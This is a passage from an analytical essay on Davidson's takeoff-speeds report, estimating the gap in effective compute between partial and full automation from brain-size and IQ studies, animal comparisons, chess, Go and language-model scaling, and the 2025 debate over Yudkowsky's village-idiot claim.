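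One strength of the derivation is that it uses only ratios, so it doesn't depend on how many operations per second the brain performs, which is notoriously uncertain. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* wouldn't be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% of its cortical synapses (the connections between nerve cells). That would greatly reduce the compute needed for 100%-AI without changing the result here.

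In his published summary, Davidson rounds the figures up to 5 IQ points for a 10% larger brain and 120 IQ points for a tenfold larger one. He calls the step from the first figure to the second "extrapolating heroically".

### What studies of brain volume have found

The derivation requires a slope, the number of IQ points that go with a given increase in brain size, but researchers have mostly reported correlations. Converting a correlation into a slope requires knowing how much brain size varies. If one standard deviation of brain volume is 10% of the average, a brain 10% larger goes with 15*r* more IQ points, where *r* is the correlation. Davidson's 4.5 points then correspond to a correlation of 0.30.

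Published correlations between brain size and IQ have fallen since scanners made it possible to measure living people's brains accurately. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) report that the first available MRI study, of healthy men, found a correlation of 0.51. A 2005 meta-analysis of 1,530 people found 0.33, and another about ten years later, with 6,778 people, found 0.24. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates then reanalysed a fifth of the available samples, covering 1,758 people, and found 0.31. They argued that the true correlation is about 0.40 for tests that measure general intelligence well.

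To find out why these results differed, Pietschnig and colleagues collected 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and combined them in many defensible ways. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. They settled on 0.24, but noted signs that selective reporting had somewhat inflated the published figures. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a similar correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 middle-aged and older participants in UK Biobank, a British health database.

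Putting these correlations into the formula, with the same assumption about how much brains vary, gives the following gaps for the range from IQ 45 to 155:

| Correlation | IQ points per 10% | Gap if compute rises with the square of size | Gap if it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 6.1 orders | 3.0 orders |
| 0.18 | 2.7 | 3.4 orders | 1.7 orders |
| 0.24 | 3.6 | 2.5 orders | 1.3 orders |
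| 0.30 | 4.5 | 2.0 orders | 1.0 order |
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 1.5 orders | 0.8 orders |

If the link between brain size and IQ is weaker than studies report, this argument implies a wider gap, because the same gain in IQ then takes a larger increase in brain size. Using the best-supported correlation, 0.24, raises Davidson's estimate of the gap from two orders of magnitude to two and a half.

Volume is also an imperfect measure of a brain's computing power, and correcting for this narrows the gap again. Davidson found one study that measured both volume and the number of nerve cells in 94 human brains. The cells were less densely packed in larger brains, so 85% more volume went with only 61% more cells. If computing power depends on the number of cells, 10% more cells goes with about 13% more volume and about 5.8 IQ points, which would reduce the gap to 1.6 orders of magnitude. Davidson left this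 correction out to be conservative and warned that he might have made an arithmetic mistake.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

The derivation also assumes that the extra brain volume causes the extra IQ points. A correlation across the population could have other causes, such as richer families providing both better nutrition and better schooling. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, since they share a home and parents. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* reported on only 36 pairs of siblings, and other early studies were about as small. All of these studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

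*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people with brain scans, siblings with larger brains tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Among 2,698 people measured by head circumference instead, the correlation was 0.19. If the ratio of IQ variation to brain volume variation is about the same within families as between strangers, a correlation of 0.18 implies 2.7 IQ points per 10% of brain volume and a gap of 3.4 orders of magnitude.

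Siblings still differ in ways that might affect both brain size and test scores. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025), a review, describes a genetic test that addresses this problem. If larger brains raise intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ. A variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could act in another way, such as by improving how synapses adjust during learning. Data from Jansen and colleagues (2020) fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction, compared with about half expected by chance.

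Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain size and IQ is probably causal. They also report that the pattern gets weaker when larger studies contribute more variants. They suspect that brain volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of nerve cells in certain critical regions. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, which uses genetic variants to test for causes, also found that a genetically larger head in infancy is associated with better test results.

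Genetic evidence of this kind can also be biased. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, which used data on 178,076 siblings, found that the apparent effects of variants on cognitive ability and education shrink when researchers compare only siblings, and that the bias in the larger estimates can distort tests of cause and effect. Lee and Morris cite later work in which the various biases for IQ nearly cancel out. Brain size probably has some causal effect on IQ, but the strength of that effect is less certain.

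Even if brain size has a causal effect on IQ, a correlation of 0.24 means that it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people. Men's brains are on average substantially larger than women's, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate. So someone with an IQ of 155 does not have a brain ten times as large as someone with an IQ of 45. Davidson calculates how much larger a brain would have to be if size alone produced the whole difference. The calculation leaves out other differences between the two people, such as harmful mutations, wiring or motivation.

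### A tenfold line drawn through a twofold range

If one standard deviation in brain volume is a tenth of the average, nearly all human brains are between 0.7 and 1.3 times the average volume. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, a difference of between six and seven successive increases of 10%. Davidson needs 24 such increases to get from IQ 45 to IQ 155. If an average brain corresponds to an IQ of 100, his line puts IQ 45 at a third of the average volume and IQ 155 at a little over three times the average. No healthy adult's brain is close to either size.

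The human data don't show whether IQ rises with brain volume along a logarithmic curve or a straight line. Davidson's version is logarithmic, with each 10% increase over the previous volume adding 4.5 points. In the straight-line version, each additional tenth of the average brain volume adds 4.5 points. For a brain 30% larger than average, the curve gives an IQ of about 112 and the straight line about 114, a difference far too small to detect among people whose IQs vary for so many other reasons. The gap grows quickly at more extreme volumes. The straight line reaches IQ 155 at 2.2 times the average volume, compared with 3.2 times for the curve, and it gives an IQ of 55 at a volume of zero. The straight line must therefore be wrong for very small brains, but that isn't evidence enough to conclude that the logarithmic curve is right.

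*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to prefer the logarithmic version. It argues that AI test results follow a simpler pattern when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and that this scale corresponds to IQ. It estimates that the 90 IQ points containing nearly all people correspond to about two orders of magnitude of effective compute. Davidson's line gives a similar figure, about 1.7, for the same range.

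Other data from AI suggest that capability rises much more slowly with compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* takes the correlation between brain size and IQ to imply a gain of perhaps two to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training compute. Recent AI systems' results in programming contests and a mathematics exam suggested a gain of about one, with large error bars. Davidson's 110 IQ points are a little over seven standard deviations, so at one per order of magnitude they would require about seven orders of magnitude rather than his two. The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation in a programming contest isn't equivalent to 15 IQ points. Still, a discrepancy this large makes it doubtful that an AI model gains as much from a 10% increase in size as a brain does. Davidson acknowledges that the error could go either way, and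 that a model might gain more than a brain because it can do more calculations in sequence and its designers can adapt the algorithm to its new size.

### The Chinchilla rule applied to brains

The reviewer objected to squaring brain size in step 4, which relies on the Chinchilla rule that a larger model learns from more data. He accepted that something similar may hold between species, because animals with more nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seem to take proportionally longer to develop. He knew of no evidence that it holds within a species, and he recommended reducing Davidson's human estimate from two orders of magnitude to one.

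As his objection shows, the derivation is inconsistent. The 4.5 points come from people who have larger brains but about the same amount of experience as everyone else, so they measure the benefit of size alone. Step 4 then counts the compute for a model that is ten times larger and also sees ten times as much data, but assumes the extra data adds no ability. A consistent calculation would either keep the data fixed, which gives one order of magnitude for 110 points, or increase the data and expect more than 110 points for the two orders. Either way, the gap is smaller than two orders of magnitude, if everything else in the derivation is right.

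For the comparison between species, the reviewer offers data on when young animals reach a particular stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist:

| Species | Nerve cells in the cortex | Age at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 250 million | 2 weeks |
| Dog | 500 million | 2 weeks |
| Monkey | 500 million to 3 billion | 1 to 2 months |
| Great ape other than human | 7.5 to 9 billion | 5 months |
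| Human | 16.3 billion | 8 months |

This is weaker evidence for a linear relation than the reviewer's description, "surprisingly good evidence", suggests. From cat to human the number of cells rises about 65-fold, but the age rises only about 17-fold. If that age is a fair measure of how much an animal has to learn from, total learning compute grows with roughly the 1.7th power of brain size, which is between Davidson's two rules. The reviewer also asked what should count as training data for a brain, and why an animal with a larger brain would have more of it. Hours awake are easy to count, but the amount learned in an hour presumably differs between a classroom and a nest.

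### Chimpanzees and rats

Davidson applies the same method to animals. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a human and slightly under a third as many synapses. He adds another factor of about three in case evolution also improved the human brain's "software", which makes the human brain effectively ten times larger. Squaring this for the Chinchilla rule gives a factor of 100. If he instead counts lifetime learning, and assumes that chimpanzees learn for about as long as humans, the factor is ten.

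A rat's brain has about a hundredth as many synapses as a human's, which Davidson adjusts to an effective thousandth to account for software. Squaring that ratio gives an effective-compute gap of six orders of magnitude. His estimate from lifetime learning is 4.5 orders of magnitude, with three from the adjusted brain size and 1.5 from the longer human childhood.

| Animal able to do 20% of tasks | Human brain's effective size advantage | Gap from the Chinchilla rule | Gap from lifetime learning |
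|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 10 times | 2 orders | 1 order |
| Rat | 1,000 times | 6 orders | 4.5 orders |

The result depends on which animal's brain size would be enough to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, by value, if evolution or a designer had fitted the brain for paid work. No real chimpanzee or rat comes close, and nobody knows how to test the hypothetical. Davidson finds the chimpanzee more plausible, though he thinks it "not crazy" that rats could manage 20% if selection had favoured it. If the starting point is a monkey, combining the reviewer's cell counts, Davidson's threefold allowance for software and the Chinchilla rule gives a gap of 2.4 to 4 orders of magnitude. The animal comparison can give any gap from one to six orders of magnitude, depending on the guess about what animal brains could do. The reviewer was willing to give it some weight but called it "very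 ungrounded".

Extending Davidson's IQ line below the human range gives another reason for doubt. A brain a third of the average human size is about eleven and a half 10% steps smaller, so the line gives a chimpanzee an IQ of about 48. Most people with that score can talk, and many can do simple paid work, but no chimpanzee has learned to hold a conversation. For a rat, with a brain a hundredth of human size, the line gives an IQ of about minus 117. Differences in software may explain the chimpanzee result, or the slope may change below the human range. Either way, a slope measured among people doesn't describe the step from ape to human, and there is little reason to trust it for an equally large step up from humans.

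### Culture as the explanation of the difference

Much of what humans can do comes from other humans, which helps explain how they build cities and spacecraft with brains only three times larger than a chimpanzee's. Through language, a child learns what millions of people found out over thousands of years, while a chimpanzee learns mainly from its own experience and from the few animals it can watch. A person with a normal human brain who grew up without language or teachers could do almost none of the tasks in Davidson's economy.

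On this explanation, a modest increase in brain size, perhaps with some changes in design and a longer childhood, made language possible. Knowledge could then build up across generations, and the amount there was to learn grew with the population instead of staying fixed at one lifetime's experience. The jump in ability was enormous because of this accumulation, so it is weak evidence of how much a threefold or tenfold increase in computation would improve a single mind.

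Developers train language models on human writing, so even a small model has access to the accumulated knowledge that chimpanzees lack. Making it ten times larger therefore won't repeat the jump from chimpanzee to human, and the effective-compute gap could be much wider than the one or two orders of magnitude that the chimpanzee-human comparison suggests.

One reply to the cultural explanation is that if a somewhat larger brain was enough to make language possible, further growth might make another ability of similar importance possible, and a small increase in compute would again have a very large effect. Supporters of the cultural view can answer that the change from learning alone to learning from everyone can happen only once. The primate record contains only one such jump, so we can't tell from it whether there will be others.

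### A single scale of ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which gives some support to ranking people on a single scale of intelligence. The reviewer thought IQ was relevant to the gap because it covers many kinds of work, practice doesn't improve it much, and harder jobs tend to demand more of it. He imagined a chart with the minimum IQ that a task demands of a person on the horizontal axis and the task's difficulty for AI, relative to humans, on the vertical axis. AI has to cross the chart from the bottom left corner to the top right. Brain size and IQ measure only the horizontal distance, so he took the result as a lower bound on the gap, and possibly a very loose one.

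He similarly expected that if someone enlarged apes' brains step by step, the apes would overtake humans at nearly everything within about a doubling of brain size, because their brains are built much like ours. AI is designed differently, so it will probably be useful in many fields well before it surpasses people in all of them. He didn't think this argument was conclusive, since an AI that was far ahead in enough fields might find ways around its weaknesses in the others, as humans have found ways around being slower than cheetahs.

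Relative to humans, AI is far better at some tasks than others. Davidson calls this comparative advantage a "very significant counterpoint" to estimates based on a single scale. His example is multiplying seven-digit numbers, which a calculator can do but a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Strengths like this let AI reach 20% of tasks with less compute, which widens the gap. He estimates a gap of about one order of magnitude from the human calculation alone. After allowing for comparative advantage, his best guess is two to three orders from human brains and about three from animals, though he still thinks a gap as small as half an order is possible.

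## How long, and how much compute, machines took to cross the human range

Machines have already crossed the human range at several skills. The time they took is evidence about the range's width that doesn't depend on brains or IQ. However, it measures the width in years, whereas Davidson's gap is a ratio of compute.

### Decades of chess, Go and checkers

AI Impacts cited a short list of such crossings as evidence against a narrow human range. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. An average club player is rated about 1500 and players of national standard above 2000, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). Go programs covered most of the human range in about 25 years. In checkers, about forty years passed between a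 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur and the program Chinook's 1994 win over the second-highest-rated player ever.

Some of these records are limited. The chess chart apparently dates from before 1993, so its last part was a forecast, though a fairly accurate one. For checkers, AI Impacts knew only the two end points.

In 2020, AI Impacts re-examined the question one skill at a time and again found that machines crossed the human range slowly in board games. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the chess crossing at about 49 years, from 1957, when the first complete chess program may have played at a beginner's level of about 800 Elo, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest rating any human has held. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger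 player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, and AI Impacts (2020) gives the same figure for checkers.

AI Impacts covers three further cases outside board games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers a strategy video game. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers sorting photographs into categories. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers diagnosing an eye disease from images.

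| Skill | Years of work before the start | Stretch crossed | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | beginner to better than any human | about 49 |
| Go | up to 19 | beginner to better than any human | more than 30 |
| Checkers | not given | beginner to better than any human | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | about 0 | just below expert to expert | about 10 |
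| Image classification | more than 14 | untrained person to trained person | 3 |

Yudkowsky's scale implies that machines should take much longer to reach the bottom of the human range than to get from there to the top. Image classifiers fit this, spending more than 14 years below the range and three years inside it. In chess and StarCraft, by contrast, programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then spent decades within the human range.

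One explanation, from Scott Alexander's 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex, is that the worst human chess players may play about as badly as anyone can, which would leave hardly any room below the human range. He compared the brain to an expensive computer that can run only the building game Minecraft, so its owner has to make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If chess uses the brain in this roundabout way, people will differ enormously in how well they play, and the range should be narrower for tasks the brain evolved to do. Alexander then gave driving as a counterexample to his own theory. It relies on recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

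He also suggested that a machine can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its overall performance stays within the human range for a long time. Chess players were still finding "anti-computer" strategies long after Deep Blue's victory. Alexander thought this explanation was true but was still surprised that the average fell within the human range so often.

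AI Impacts cautioned from the start that most of its cases, including the best documented, were board games, and that it had not investigated others, such as poker and arithmetic. The three-year crossing in image classification suggests that the caution was justified. The choice of end points also affects the figures. In diabetic retinopathy, the systems started just below expert level, so the ten-year figure covers only the very top of the range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that tried to extend the list, met a similar obstacle because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

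### Go and chess in orders of magnitude

To turn a crossing into compute, one needs to know how many Elo points a given increase in compute buys. On the Elo scale, a lead of *d* points gives the stronger player these odds of winning:

odds = 10^(d / 400)

A lead of 200 points makes the odds about three to one, and a lead of 400 makes them ten to one.

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how much training compute it takes to cross the human range in Go. Davidson puts the gap between an intermediate amateur and the world's best player at about 2800 Elo. From published results for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, he estimates that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points. Crossing the human range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or about one to three orders of magnitude more compute.

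Davidson adds that the starting point should be a level at which someone could get paid. Professional Go players start at about 2700 Elo and the best player is rated about 3800, so he starts a little below the professionals, at 2400. That leaves 1400 points, half the original distance, which corresponds to 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute. He summarises the evidence from Go as a gap of about one order of magnitude.

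These returns are very steep. By the odds formula, a program that gains 300 points from doubling its training compute beats its earlier self 85% of the time, and one that gains 700 points wins 98% of the time. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports much smaller returns in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind method that also learns from self-play, and found that ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo. A doubling then adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three.

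Jones offers a toy model that would produce returns of about this size. Each player draws random numbers, one for each unit of compute, and whoever has the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time, because two thirds of the numbers are theirs. The odds of winning always equal the ratio of the players' compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 400 Elo. Jones allows that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

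Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that Elo also rises with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, with similar slopes in the two games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope in Hex stayed constant across board sizes. The slope in Go may differ, but if the Hex figure applied, Davidson's 2800 points would take 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute, and his 1400 points would take 2.8.

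In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. The team that built Deep Blue had used a similar figure, 200 points, to plan how much hardware it needed to beat Kasparov. At 242 points per tenfold increase, going from 1300 to 2800 Elo takes 6.2 orders of magnitude more computing power.

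Chess programs get so little from more computing power because they look ahead through possible moves, and every extra move multiplies the number of positions to examine. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* reports an experiment in which looking one move further ahead added about 200 Elo. Combined with the figure from Thompson and colleagues, this implies that each further move requires nearly seven times as much computing power.

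Thompson and colleagues also studied Go and found a gain of 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, compute would have to grow by more than 11 orders of magnitude to gain Davidson's 2800 points, whereas he estimated one to three for Go.

| Evidence | Elo per factor of ten | Elo to cross | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, training compute, from a bit below professional (Davidson) | 1000 to 2300 | 1400 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
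| Go, training compute, from intermediate amateur (Davidson) | 1000 to 2300 | 2800 | 1 to 3 |
| Go range at the Hex slope, training compute (Jones) | 500 | 2800 | 5.6 |
| Chess, compute used in play (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 1500 | 6.2 |
| Go, compute used in play (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 2800 | 11.4 |

Part of the disagreement is about which compute to count. Thompson and colleagues measured the compute a program uses while playing, whereas Davidson's gap refers to training compute. For most of the history of computer chess there was little or no training to count, because programmers wrote the rules for judging a position by hand. Jones found that the two kinds of compute can substitute for each other in Hex, where ten times more training replaced about 15 times more compute during play. At that rate, the 6.2 orders of magnitude in chess correspond to about 5.3 orders of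 training compute, so the distinction alone explains little of the difference. The conversion is uncertain, though, because Jones varied the amount of search by less than three orders of magnitude.

The choice of programs probably explains another part of the difference. Davidson's slope comes from one successful method at different amounts of training, while the slopes from Thompson and colleagues come from many programs over several decades, most of which used weaker methods. Algorithms and hardware improved over the same decades, so better algorithms may account for some of the 242 points. The improvement in algorithms also means that effective compute in chess must have grown by more than 6.2 orders of magnitude. Thompson and colleagues report from another study that a modern chess program could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer of 1994.

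Davidson's figure of about one order of magnitude therefore depends heavily on the AlphaGo Zero results and on starting the measurement near the professional level. It is at the low end of what the evidence from games supports.

### Slow in years and short in compute

A crossing can take decades even if it spans a small range of compute, because the time also depends on how fast compute grows. Chess programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. At that rate, 6.2 orders of magnitude take 44 years, close to the forty in AI Impacts' first record. Davidson estimates that the largest AI training runs were growing about tenfold every two years when he wrote. At that pace, 6.2 orders would take a little over 12 years and two orders would take four, so the forty years in chess are a poor guide to how long a similar crossing would take now.

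Chess programs also improved steadily, gaining an average of 37.6 Elo a year according to Thompson and colleagues. Exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains in Elo, with no visible acceleration as programs passed the level of club players, masters or the world champion.

The history of Go is harder to explain with compute alone. At 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, crossing two orders takes about 14 years, but Go programs took more than 30. A commenter on Alexander's essay who claimed to be very good at both chess and Go gave a reason. In chess, counting the pieces gives a decent idea of who is winning, so a program mostly needs the power to look further ahead. In Go, a stone's value depends on how it interacts with stones all over the board, sometimes 40 moves later. Programmers didn't know how to judge that, so for years faster computers helped only a little.

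Later progress combined more money and hardware with better methods. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol roughly twenty years after Deep Blue's match. According to Thompson and colleagues, it used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, a difference of nearly four orders of magnitude.

Once a method exists, a machine can cross the human range very fast. The game of Hex dates from 1942, but despite sustained attention from researchers, computers overtook people on large boards only in 2020. Yet a program trained by Jones went from random moves to perfect play on a nine-by-nine board in under three hours on a single graphics card. That training run relied on a method and hardware that people had taken decades to develop.

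Davidson defines the gap with algorithms held fixed at their 2020 level, so time spent waiting for an invention doesn't widen it. The compute figures are therefore the relevant ones if today's methods can do every task with enough scale. But if some tasks need an idea nobody has had, the years machines took to cross the human range are a better warning of how long full automation could take.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and two more jumps

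Davidson's second estimate from within a single domain uses language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a large, visible improvement on GPT-2 (2019), and he estimates that it took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. His "extremely rough sense" is that, once AI can readily perform 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it perform all of them. That would take five orders of magnitude, which he reduces to about four to allow for the Chinchilla rule and for techniques, such as better prompting, that may raise the benefit of scale.

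The inputs to this estimate differ a great deal in quality:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 100 times | published estimates of training runs |
| Better algorithms between the two | about 3 times | assumption |
| Improvements of this size needed to go from 20% to 100% of language tasks | two | judgement |
| Reduction for better scaling | one order | judgement |

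Only the first of these is an empirical estimate, and it describes two systems that were both far below the 20% level. If Davidson had guessed one improvement instead of two, the unadjusted gap would have been 2.5 orders of magnitude, and with three it would have been 7.5. He also mentions that people may be worse at noticing differences in intelligence between systems far below their own level than between systems close to it, which is a reason to distrust such impressions.

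As a check, Davidson looked at papers on large collections of language tests and found that about two orders of magnitude more training compute raised scores by roughly 10 to 40%. He considers this broadly consistent with his estimate. If those are percentage points, and if test scores rose in step with the share of tasks AI can do, going from 20% to 100% would take four to 16 orders of magnitude, which puts his estimate of four at the bottom of the range. Either assumption could be wrong, but the check still gives his guess little independent support.

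### Language models at the mathematical olympiad

Unlike the chess and Go programs, language models are general systems, so their progress through the human range is closer to what the old argument was about. They reached a clear upper milestone in mid-2025, when two systems based on language models met the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students in which about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

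The length of the crossing depends on when it began. It took well under a year if language models barely reasoned until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and similar models began to work through problems at length before answering. It took a little over two years if it began with GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023 and could already outdo many adults in a written test, and five years if it began with GPT-3. All of these periods are far shorter than the crossings in chess and Go, but far longer than the day that separates an average person from Einstein in Alexander's illustration.

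An olympiad medal shows a general system going from weak to outstanding human performance at a demanding skill within a few years. It isn't equivalent to Einstein's work, though, and the problems are short, with answers that a jury can check.

Redwood Research roughly estimates a gain of one standard deviation for each factor of ten in effective compute. At that rate, going from an average contestant to the best in a thousand, a gain of about three standard deviations, would take about three orders of magnitude more effective compute. That is more than Davidson's figure for Go and less than the one for chess.

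### The dispute of 2025

The progress of language models led to an argument in 2025 about whether the village-idiot claim had failed, after someone wrote publicly that the main lesson of recent years was how wrong the picture of a tiny gap had been. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he said this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. He added that the whole stretch had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

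Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, welcomed the admission. He had long thought the claim was the most obvious thing Yudkowsky and his colleagues had got wrong about AI, and he thought they had never publicly faced up to it.

Another researcher objected that the 2008 essay makes no prediction about dates. The essay compares the differences between people with the much larger differences possible in principle, the researcher said, and language models had not changed that comparison. Shlegeris conceded the point and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky said that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but that the amount of room above Einstein had never been in question.

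Yudkowsky's clarification separates two claims that his supporters and critics had often treated as one. He withdrew his expectation about calendar time but not the claim about brain design, which does not imply that expectation without further premises.

It is less clear how badly the expectation failed. Shlegeris remembered people around Yudkowsky expecting AI to go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. He thought many of their other predictions made sense only on that assumption. By that standard, the expectation would be seriously wrong if AI spent several years in the human range. Others replied that a rise over a few years would still look almost vertical on a chart of the whole history of AI.

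The 7% figure supports this reply less than it seems to, because a short period can include a large share of the total effort. The figure comes to about five years, but training runs used unusually large amounts of compute in those years. At a growth rate of tenfold every two years, training compute increases by 2.5 orders of magnitude in five years, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

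Some defenders of the narrow-range claim argued that language models are the wrong test. Models trained on human-written text quickly reach a roughly human level by imitation, they said, but then improve more slowly because there is much less text by brilliant people and it is harder to select. A related defence is that language models make up for modest intelligence with vast knowledge, which is a slow way to cross the human range. On this view, an AI that learned and reasoned more as people do might still cross it very quickly.

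This defence implies that progress should have slowed once models reached the level of their training text. A critic replied that measured performance had kept rising smoothly with the logarithm of compute, and that the length of the tasks models could complete had, if anything, grown faster after GPT-4 than before. The defenders can answer that these measures don't capture what they mean by intelligence, but their version of the claim is very hard to test without a way to measure that.

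The other main defence was that the 2008 picture had predicted how similar today's models are. The best ones differ from second-rate ones mainly in details of design and training, much as Yudkowsky thought Einstein's brain differed from the village idiot's by "engine tweaks". One defender also predicted from this that the hardware used to train the best models of 2025 would be enough for a superintelligence if the algorithms were better. Developers have since matched the original GPT-4 with far fewer resources, which fits that view. It fits Davidson's framework equally well, since effective compute counts this kind of improvement.

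### One skill and the whole economy

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought Davidson should drop most of the evidence from single skills, because the gap is the distance between the tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. AI has fully crossed the human range at some skills and not started on others, which the reviewer took as a perfect illustration of why a crossing at one skill is the wrong kind of evidence.

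An estimate of the gap based on the full range of ability at Go could be too large, because only the very best players make a living from the game and because much of the difference between players comes from motivation and experience. Davidson's higher start point corrects for part of this. The estimate could also be far too small, because a single skill doesn't reflect how much kinds of work differ in difficulty.

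Suppose that matching the weakest paid translator takes 10^25 FLOP of training and matching the best takes 10^26, while the figures for diagnosing plumbing faults are 10^31 and 10^32. The human range for each skill is then one order of magnitude wide. But going from AI that matches the weakest translator to AI that can do both jobs would require increasing training compute from 10^25 to at least 10^31 FLOP, or at least six orders of magnitude.

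Davidson accepts that single skills understate the gap, especially in the case of Go. He had said he put more weight on Go than on the GPT comparison, because Go ratings include human players. Yet from results of about one order of magnitude for Go and about four for language models, he arrives at a soft lower bound of four and a tentative best guess of five. His best guess is higher than either result, so the differences between tasks must account for the rest.

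The reviewer asked him to explain what crossing the human range in one skill has to do with automating a share of the economy. The connection can be explained for language, because paid work with language runs from routine letters to legal argument, and a system that gets better at language in general can take on more of these tasks. The width of that range therefore bears on the gap between partial and full automation, though only for the part of the economy that depends on language. Go lacks this connection, since a program that improves from professional to world champion can't do any additional jobs.

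## Estimates from how much harder some tasks are than others

Davidson expects the gap to be wider than the human range at any single skill, mainly because of comparative advantage. An AI can outperform everyone at one task and fail at another that any teenager could do. Even if all people were equally good at everything, the gap could still be enormous, because some kinds of paid work are much harder for AI than others.

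An invented economy with five kinds of work makes this easier to see on Moravec's landscape, in the version from *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, with market value as area and difficulty for AI relative to people as height:

| Kind of work | Share of all pay | Compute AI needs (2020-FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10% | 10^26 |
| Bookkeeping | 15% | 10^28 |
| Programming | 25% | 10^29 |
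| Management | 45% | 10^31 |
| Repairs in old houses | 5% | 10^34 |

AI can do a fifth of tasks, weighted by pay, once it can do bookkeeping, which takes 10^28 FLOP of effective compute. It can do all tasks at 10^34 FLOP, so Davidson's gap is six orders of magnitude. The reviewer measures from the easiest task to the hardest, which gives eight. Leaving out the hardest tasks, which account for 5% of pay, cuts Davidson's figure to three.

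Nobody has drawn this map for the real economy. Davidson has to estimate its relief from a few comparisons between tasks.

### Where the differences come from

Human abilities come from evolution and childhood, while AI's come from training data, so there is little reason for the same tasks to be hard for both. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists several features that favour AI. AI does well at tasks that resemble its training, such as predicting the next word of a text, and at tasks with plenty of human examples to learn from. It also benefits from memorising a lot of information and from never getting tired or bored. It has an advantage where checking an answer is easier than finding one, because this makes training data easier to produce. AI does worse where it has to practise in a simulation and then perform in the real world, where feedback comes slowly, or where a single mistake can be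 disastrous, as in driving.

Davidson treats all of these as differences in training compute, which suits some better than others. More compute can allow more practice when feedback comes slowly, but it won't produce recordings of how plumbers diagnose a leak if nobody has made them. The training compute needed for that task depends on how well AI can learn without such recordings.

### The GPT benchmarks

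Davidson's most detailed estimate starts from *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) by Lukas Finnveden, who later gave him feedback on the report. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, the largest of them GPT-3, on many language benchmarks. Finnveden followed OpenAI in sorting the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and put the scores on a common scale:

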